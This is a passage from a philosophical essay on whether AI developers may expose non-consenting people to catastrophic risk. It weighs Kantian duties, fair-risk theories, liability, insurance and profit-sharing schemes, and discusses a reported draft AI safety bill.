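Suppose a developer trains a model on a translator's published work without asking her, so he can sell cheap translations to her customers. Suppose too that using her work counts as using her, which is disputed. His immediate end is to win those customers. Whether she can share that end depends on what "can" means.

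If the test rules out only ends that are logically impossible to share, the translator can share his, because she might be sick of translating and glad to see the customers go. This version of the test excuses almost everyone. Even a lender who expects repayment might still hope for a default, because it would ruin a borrower he dislikes. Some philosophers reply that a man who doesn't want repayment isn't really making a loan.

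On Korsgaard's version of the consent test, a person can't share someone's end if his behaviour stops her from choosing whether to contribute to it. Someone who profits by putting another person at risk without asking her therefore fails the test, at least if she had a right to the choice. If he had asked and she had agreed, he would pass however he divided the money.

The third version relies on Kant's principle that anyone who wills an end must also will the necessary means in her power or give up the end. On this version, a person can't share someone else's end if pursuing it would defeat another end of hers that she wouldn't give up even if she knew the consequences. In the encyclopedia's example, a patient who hopes to attend his daughter's wedding can't share a doctor's end of removing his heart and lungs. If the translator is determined to keep earning her living by translating, she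 can't share the developer's end of taking her customers, and he uses her merely as a means. But if her son has a disease that AI might cure, she can share the developer's ultimate end, and judged by that end, he doesn't use her merely as a means.

Judging by the immediate end avoids excusing everyone who has a good cause, but it also condemns conduct that isn't wrong. Two players may each want to be the only player of the year. Each uses the other, since nobody can win without an opponent, and neither can share the other's end. The test implies that both act wrongly even if they follow every rule. OpenAI's engineers can't share Anthropic's aim of staying ahead of them either, but it isn't wrong to beat OpenAI by making a better product. The translator may also object less to losing customers to a competitor than to the developer taking her work to win them.

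The test gives the farmer even less protection. She could share the aim of raising Anthropic's revenue, because its revenue doesn't stop her from farming or leaving her land to her children. Extinction would stop her, but extinction isn't the developer's end. Redescribing his end as "getting ahead at a one-in-ten risk to everyone" doesn't help, because Kant's principle is about ends that make other ends impossible to achieve, and a one-in-ten chance of losing her farm doesn't make farming impossible. If we adjust the test to cover risks, we have to ask how large a risk she could sensibly accept and for what benefit, which is Parfit's question. As it stands, the test rules out a developer's attempt to beat rivals who chose to compete, but not the danger he imposes on a farmer who made no such choice.

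### Risks in both directions

Theories of fair risk address her complaint more directly. The American legal scholar George Fletcher proposed one in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972). On his theory, if two planes collide, neither pilot owes the other compensation unless one of them was at fault, because each had exposed the other to the same kind of danger. If a plane falls on a house, the owner can claim compensation even from a careful pilot, because the owner had not exposed the pilot to any comparable danger.

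Two companies racing to build a superintelligence are like the two pilots, and the farmer is like the owner of the house. The risk isn't mutual just because the developer would die too. Pilots usually die when their planes fall on houses, and that doesn't make the risk mutual either. On Fletcher's view, it depends on who creates the danger for whom. Each customer contributes very little to the danger by paying for the next model, but the farmer contributes nothing.

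However, Fletcher was explaining who should pay after an accident, not which risks people may take. Airlines may fly over the farmer's house as long as they pay if a plane hits it. So the fact that AI risk is one-sided shows only that developers would owe her compensation, which she could not receive if everyone were dead.

Sven Ove Hansson's standard in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) does cover whether the risk is permissible. He starts from the presumption that nobody may expose another person to risk. Since this would rule out most of ordinary life, he allows exposure if it is part of an equitable social practice of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. For example, a man who never drives is still endangered by cars, but he also benefits from the food and ambulances that reach him by road.

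AI might also work to the farmer's advantage, if the new medicine reaches her. But Hansson requires the practice to be equitable too. If AI gave her a free weather forecast and Amazon a hundred billion dollars, she would be slightly better off but could fairly ask why she got so little for facing the same chance of death.

It is hard to say how broadly to define the practice. A developer could define it as modern technology as a whole, which has already given the farmer vaccines and better seed. But a company could then justify almost any new danger by pointing to what other people's inventions had done for her. It seems fairer to compare what she gets from the kind of work that endangers her with what she could get from a safer version of it.

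### The people who decide

Hélène Hermansson and Hansson, in *A Three-Party Model Tool for Ethical Risk Analysis* (2007), ask who decides on a risk, who gains from it and who is exposed to it. They then check how far these groups overlap, and whether the people who decide benefit from other people's exposure. For AI the answers look roughly like this:

| | Decides? | Gains? | Exposed? |
|---|---|---|---|
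| Anthropic's founders | Yes | About $20 billion each, before any gifts | Yes |
| Amazon and Google shareholders | No vote in Anthropic | About $260 billion on paper | Yes |
| People who use ChatGPT without paying | No | Free help | Yes |
| The farmer | No | Perhaps medicine later | Yes |

The founders bear the risk too, unlike a factory owner who lives upwind of his own chimney, and that counts in their favour. But people who stand to gain more can sensibly accept more risk. By Bostrom's formula, someone whose quality of life would rise by a tenth, with no change in lifespan, could accept a risk of up to about 9%, while someone who gains nothing should accept none. So even an honest founder who judged by his own prospects would accept too much risk on the farmer's behalf.

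Anthropic has tried to correct for this. A separate trust elects most of its board, and the company says it balances its stockholders' interests against those of people "materially affected by our conduct". That description covers the farmer, but she can't choose or dismiss the trustees.

The same conflict of interest arises when a developer helps write the law. In October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing a draft bill to members of Congress. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model under the draft only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, and only a federal judge could order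 the suspension.

The threshold limits when the government may halt a model. The draft would also make developers test their models and submit to independent evaluation, whether or not a model crosses the threshold. An opinion piece in Zeteo unfairly took the threshold to mean that Anthropic thinks a model should be allowed to kill up to 50 people. The proposal mirrors language in California's laws, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

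The word "imminent" matters more than the threshold of 50 deaths, which extinction would easily exceed. A danger that grows over ten years of new models may never be imminent for any one of them. In June Anthropic had asked for governments to be able to block models that pose a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", as quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, and a risk can be significant long before it is imminent. A competing bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown itself, but it was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

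### Paying for the danger

Liability works well for falling planes because the airline and the courts survive the crash. Nobody could sue or pay damages after human extinction, so liability gives AI developers no reason to avoid causing it. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed a partial remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would add punitive damages when an AI causes a smaller accident that could have been far worse, so that developers pay in advance for disasters that would leave nobody able to collect.

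The damages soon become too large to pay. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, which is 8,000 expected deaths, and a one-in-a-hundred chance of causing a smaller accident that a court could deal with. At $10 million a life, roughly the figure American regulators use, the expected loss from extinction is $80 billion. To charge the developer for all of it, the court would have to award $8 trillion after the smaller accident, more than five times what Anthropic was worth when it listed. If the chance of extinction were one in ten, the award would be a hundred thousand times larger.

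A law could instead require developers to carry insurance. Anthropic warned investors that the insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. If insurers refused, the requirement would amount to a ban. That might be a good result, since an insurer has less reason than a developer to play down the danger. But insurers would focus on disasters that leave survivors to make claims, such as an AI wrecking a power grid. They could insure against extinction cheaply, because nobody would be left to claim, so their decisions would not reflect that risk.

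Developers could also pay people beforehand, as employers pay extra for dangerous work. But even with Anthropic's shares 45% above their offer price, as Hindustan Times reports, dividing all of Anthropic's and OpenAI's stock equally among everyone alive would give each person only about $430. Few people would accept a one-in-ten chance of death for that sum, and those who did would mostly be very poor. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a rich man who offers to pay for a poor woman's children to attend excellent schools if she becomes his personal slave. She may understand the terms and agree without being threatened, but many people would still say he is just using her.

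### Sharing the winnings

Under the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, a company would promise in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits, so that the gains are shared if the gamble succeeds. In their illustrative schedule, the company owes nothing on yearly profits below 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and 50% of those above 10%.

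A company would owe nothing until its annual profit reached 0.1% of world output, or about $120 billion of roughly $120 trillion. Even Anthropic's total revenue is currently running below that threshold. A company with $2.4 trillion in annual profit would owe about $250 billion, or $31 for each person alive. Signing the clause costs companies little today, which makes it easier for them to accept, but it also pays people nothing for the risks they already bear.

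Still, it could change what the farmer has reason to accept. If her share made her life a quarter better without making it longer, she could accept a risk of up to 20% under Bostrom's formula, instead of none. Thirty-one dollars a year wouldn't do that, but a fund that brought her good medicine might. Such a fund would also help meet Hansson's condition that the practice work to her advantage.

But sharing the gains doesn't give her a say. Suppose your neighbour bets your house at a casino without asking you and promises you half the winnings. This is a better deal than if he kept everything, but he still had no right to bet the house. If he had asked first, the promise might have persuaded you to agree. Profit-sharing is most useful as part of an offer that people are free to turn down.

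### If nobody made a profit

If a charity trained the same model on modest salaries and gave all the benefits away equally, the farmer could no longer complain that others were getting rich at her risk, or that greed had affected the charity's judgement. But she would face the same danger and could still ask who had given the charity permission. So unequal gains probably make the wrong worse but are not the main part of it.

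A survey could test whether other people see it this way. Researchers would describe the same danger to two groups, tell one that a few shareholders will keep most of the gains and the other that everyone will share them equally, and ask each person for the highest risk they would accept. If the answers hardly differed, people would seem to care much more about the danger, or their lack of a say, than about how the gains are divided. The survey couldn't settle whether to judge a developer by his immediate or his ultimate end, since that is a dispute about what counts as using someone merely as a means.

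Developers partly control whether the practice benefits the farmer. Before training their next models, they could sign enforceable contracts that set out who will receive new medicines and at what price. Until they do, she has only their word that she will benefit.

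## Can AI's promised benefits outweigh a duty not to use people?

Suppose the developers do sign those contracts, and the new medicine would reach the farmer and everyone else. A Kantian could still object that we may pursue good ends only by permissible means. Applied to AI, the argument is a reconstruction:

1. Curing disease falls under beneficence, an imperfect duty, which leaves latitude in how and how far to fulfil it.
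2. The ban on using people merely as means is a perfect duty, which leaves no such latitude.
3. If we can help some people only by breaking a perfect duty to others, we must find another way to help or not help.
4. So if building a dangerous AI uses people merely as means, no cure can make it permissible, however many lives it would save.

### Why helping leaves latitude

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant defines a perfect duty as one that allows no exception for the sake of inclination (4:421). To sort duties, he imagines everyone acting on the same principle. If everyone short of money made false promises, nobody would believe a promise, so the principle would defeat itself. A world in which nobody helped anyone could exist, but Kant thinks we couldn't *will* it, because any of us might need help one day. He says making false promises conflicts with strict duty, while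 never helping others conflicts only with wide duty (4:424).

Barbara Herman (2014), in *Thinking About Imperfect Duties*, describes imperfect duties as incomplete, in that they give us a required end but not a required action. One person might help others by nursing and another by giving money. Kant says that the law can't specify exactly how we should act for such an end or how much we should do (6:390). Perfect duties leave less room for choice. Galvin (2025), in *Kant on Imperfect Duties*, points out that someone who owes $5 can pay in cash or by cheque, but can't settle the debt with a single dollar.

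Kantians disagree about how much latitude the duty to help leaves. Galvin thinks we may sometimes pass up a chance to help just to pursue our own happiness. Pauline Kleingeld and Jens Timmermann think only another duty can excuse us. They rely on Kant's remark that a wide duty only lets us limit one duty by another, as when love of our parents limits love of our neighbours, and doesn't permit exceptions. On their reading, a developer who could cure disease would have much less freedom to do something else. He still couldn't use people to find the cure, since Kleingeld also holds that we may not help someone if that requires lying.

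### Which strict duty the argument needs

If a developer endangers the farmer only as a side effect, he probably isn't using her. Unless he breaks some other strict duty, we may then weigh the benefits against the dangers, and a good enough prospect of cures could outweigh them.

The obvious candidate is the duty not to put a stranger's life at serious risk. But it is hard to show by Kant's test that this duty is strict. Herman raised the problem for killing people when it is convenient. We can conceive of a world where everyone does this, though we couldn't will it. So the duty not to kill for convenience seems imperfect, which would absurdly give us latitude in how far we follow it. The same problem would arise for endangering people. Kleingeld answers, as Galvin explains, that we have latitude only in how we carry out a principle that duty tells us to adopt, such as helping others, and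 that acting on a principle we couldn't will for everyone is always wrong.

If Kleingeld is right, the developer needs a principle that he could will everyone to act on. Suppose his principle is to take a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone if success might cure disease. If ten developers acted on it and their risks were independent, together they would have about a 65% chance of killing everyone, including the patients they hoped to cure. His principle works well only if most others don't adopt it, much like the false promise. He could change it so that only the first developer may take the risk, but in a race they all hope to be first. An ambulance driver doesn't have this problem, because every ambulance in a city can hurry without killing most of the patients.

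This supports a strict duty against very large risks, but not against tiny ones. If each of the ten developers took a one-in-a-billion risk, the total risk would be about one in a hundred million, and weighing that against the cures would make more sense.

### When saving patients conflicts with protecting strangers

Suppose exposing the farmer to the risk does break a strict duty. A developer might reply that he also has a duty to Luis, who is old and has eight years left to live, and that the two duties conflict.

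Kant says that duties can't conflict (6:224), because a duty is something we must do and we can't be bound to do two incompatible things. But "grounds of obligation" can conflict. These are considerations that may or may not be enough to create a duty, and Kant says the stronger one prevails. The farmer's danger is a ground for holding back, and Luis's illness is a ground for going ahead. If the farmer's danger is the stronger ground, the developer has no duty to go ahead, so he doesn't wrong Luis by stopping.

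The passage doesn't explain which grounds are stronger. Timmermann (2013), in *Kantian Dilemmas?*, agrees that Kant leaves no room for genuine dilemmas, but finds it hard to say in theory what makes one ground stronger than another. The philosopher Mark White thinks an imperfect duty can sometimes prevail, which would let us lie to a murderer to save an innocent person.

In Cato Unbound's *Kant vs. White on Conflicts of Duty* (2016), Gregory Salmieri, who says he isn't a Kant scholar, finds no basis for White's view in Kant. As a teenage blues guitarist, Salmieri made it a rule to take every chance to perform. When a bar manager asked whether he was over 21, that rule seemed to conflict with the duty not to lie. But Kant's duty to develop our talents didn't require him to play the guitar, let alone in that bar. Similarly, a developer may make it his rule to cure disease by building a superintelligence,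 but the duty to help people doesn't require him to do it that way. He could build a narrower AI for medical research, or pay for clinics. The comparison is weaker if only a superintelligence could save Luis.

Salam (2014), in *Perfect and Imperfect Rights, Duties and Obligations*, finds more direct evidence against White. Kant says in his lectures that imperfect duties "always succumb to perfect ones". In one example, a friend who has been kind to you falls into distress, but you have set aside your money to repay a debt. Kant thinks you must repay the debt, even if your creditor is rich and delaying payment would do you no harm.

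Kant also considers a proposal to spare a condemned criminal who agrees to dangerous experiments, so that doctors can learn something that benefits everyone (6:332). He says a court would reject this with contempt because "justice ceases to be justice if it can be bought for any price whatsoever". The proposal resembles a developer's argument that cures justify the danger. But Kant is objecting to a court waiving punishment in exchange for medical knowledge, so the example shows only that he wouldn't let medical benefits override justice. A critic would still have to show that endangering the farmer is unjust.

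Salam doubts that Kant can justify giving perfect duties priority. He finds twelve ways Kant distinguishes them from imperfect duties, and argues that none explains why perfect duties should always take priority. For example, Kant connects perfect duties with preserving humanity and imperfect duties with furthering it. But saving someone's life surely preserves humanity, and it falls under beneficence, which is an imperfect duty. Salam concludes that perfect duties sometimes take priority, and that otherwise we are free to choose. If so, the developer might be permitted to endanger the farmer for Luis's sake, but would never be required to.

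### Whether a speculative cure counts as rescue

The developer could argue that saving Luis isn't ordinary beneficence. *Rescue and the Duty to Aid* (2001) defends a perfect duty to rescue, which covers a child drowning in front of us, and a separate imperfect duty to help needy people in distant places. *Distributive Justice and Beneficence* makes a similar distinction and leaves us discretion over how and when to help the needy during our lives. If curing Luis counts as rescue, there are perfect duties on both sides, and a rule that puts perfect duties before imperfect ones can't decide between them.

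Herman's work suggests that we shouldn't expect classifying the duty to settle the question. She accepts that other people's needs make some claim on us, even when those people live far away. In *Duty and Deontology* (2024), she treats duty as a principle for deliberating about what is valuable, and questions the idea that we have no further moral work to do once we have picked the right option. She isn't discussing AI, but on this approach a developer who holds back for the farmer's sake would still have to think about Luis, and might owe it to him to look for a safer way to treat him.

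People like Luis are dying now, and a developer could easily learn some of their names, although nobody knows which patients a future AI would save. But the cure is speculative. A lifeguard who sees a swimmer in trouble knows how to reach her, while the developer doesn't know whether his system will cure anything, or whether it will do so within eight years. He is more like an engineer designing a better lifeboat. The engineer may eventually save far more people than the lifeguard, but if he takes a weekend off, we wouldn't say that he has left somebody to drown.

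But if a company already had a safe, tested cure and kept it from Luis, that would be much more like leaving the child in the water.

Even a strict duty of rescue has limits. Rulli and Millum (2014) find large gaps in bioethicists' understanding of how strong such duties are and when they apply. A lifeguard may have to ruin his clothes to save a swimmer, but he can't pull a life-jacket off someone else who needs it. So even if the developer must try to rescue Luis, it doesn't follow that he may endanger the farmer to do it.

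### Letting patients die and putting strangers in danger

People will also die if superintelligence is never built. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares titled their 2025 book against building it *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say that if *nobody* builds it, everyone dies. Because people are already dying every day, he describes the choice as one between different risky paths, not between a risky path and a safe one.

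A Kantian can answer that failing to help someone differs from endangering someone. If the developer stops, Luis dies of a disease the developer didn't cause, whereas carrying on would create a danger to the farmer. Kant makes a related contrast when he says that humanity could survive if nobody contributed to other people's happiness, provided nobody intentionally took anything away from it (4:430). But the developer doesn't *intend* to take anything from the farmer, so this remark doesn't clearly apply to the case.

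Ordinary cases support the distinction better. Most of us could give more to hospitals than we do, and some people die because we don't, but we aren't as bad as someone who poisons patients.

Some consequentialists who favour faster AI development reject the distinction, especially for AI. They think AI would clearly benefit people alive today, whereas the long-term case for delay is uncertain, so developers may speed up AI as long as they take adequate safety measures. They are right that Luis's death matters as much as the farmer's. But if the distinction never matters, a drug company that kills a thousand people in a secret trial does nothing worse than one that decides not to develop a drug that would have saved a thousand. A more plausible objection is that AI differs from the secret trial because the farmer might benefit too. This gives her a reason to accept the risk, but doesn't show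 that the developer may impose it without asking her.

The distinction is less helpful to a government that wants to ban the work. A developer who stops merely fails to help Luis, but a government that stops the developer prevents someone else from helping him. Holding back a lifeguard is much worse than not swimming out yourself. But the government would be right to stop a lifeguard who could reach the swimmer only by driving a speedboat through a crowd of bathers. So a government needs good evidence of serious danger before it bans the work, whereas a developer who has promised nobody a cure can stop without it.

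### Using one person to save a million

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests Kant's absolute ban on using people merely as means with a case in which we save a million people from nuclear fire by using one person who has no chance to refuse. Some philosophers think this wouldn't be wrong. They could say that using someone merely as a means is always wrong *pro tanto*, meaning that there is always a strong moral reason against it, but that other reasons can outweigh it. They would then have to say when other reasons do outweigh it.

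It's hard to insist that the million must burn. Kant himself left some questions about sacrifice open, such as whether Curtius, a Roman hero who threw himself to certain death to save his country, was murdering himself (6:423). But Curtius sacrificed only his own life, so even if Kant had approved, that wouldn't show that we may sacrifice someone else.

If large numbers can override the ban, a developer who sees curing everyone as a larger version of the nuclear case must also count the billions of people he endangers. Let *x* be the chance that his AI kills everyone, and suppose success would save everyone from a death they would otherwise suffer. The gamble then saves at most (1 − *x*)/*x* people for each expected death.

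| Chance that AI kills everyone | Most people saved per expected death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 1% | 99 |
| 0.38% | about 262 |
| One in a million | about 1 million |

At a one-in-ten risk, the gamble's ratio is far below the million to one of the nuclear case. Someone who would override the ban at a ratio of a thousand to one could accept a risk of only about 0.1%.

The developer could argue that we should count years of life instead of lives. If success gave people 1,400 more years instead of 40, a gamble with a 10% chance of catastrophe would gain about 306 expected years for each one lost. If success added only 20 years, the ratio would be 4.5 to one. Both ratios are far below a million to one. In the nuclear case, there is also no other way to save the million people, whereas a developer may be able to wait for better safety research or use a less dangerous AI.

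A ban that can be overridden could also fail to protect developers. If we may use one person to save a million, a government could presumably trick an engineer into revealing how to shut down a system that endangers eight billion people. An absolute ban would protect the engineer, at least if it covers all deception.

Defenders of an overridable ban could make progress by agreeing on how many lives must be saved for each one lost before they look at any estimates for AI. Someone who settled on a hundred to one would have to reject a 10% risk but could accept the superforecasters' 0.38%, if success would save everyone. The dispute would then be largely about the size of the risk and the likely benefits. It would be less pressing if narrower AI systems produced the cures, because Luis would no longer need anyone to take the gamble. None of this would persuade someone who thinks the ban is absolute,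 but that person would still have to show that endangering the farmer counts as using the farmer or breaks another equally strict duty.
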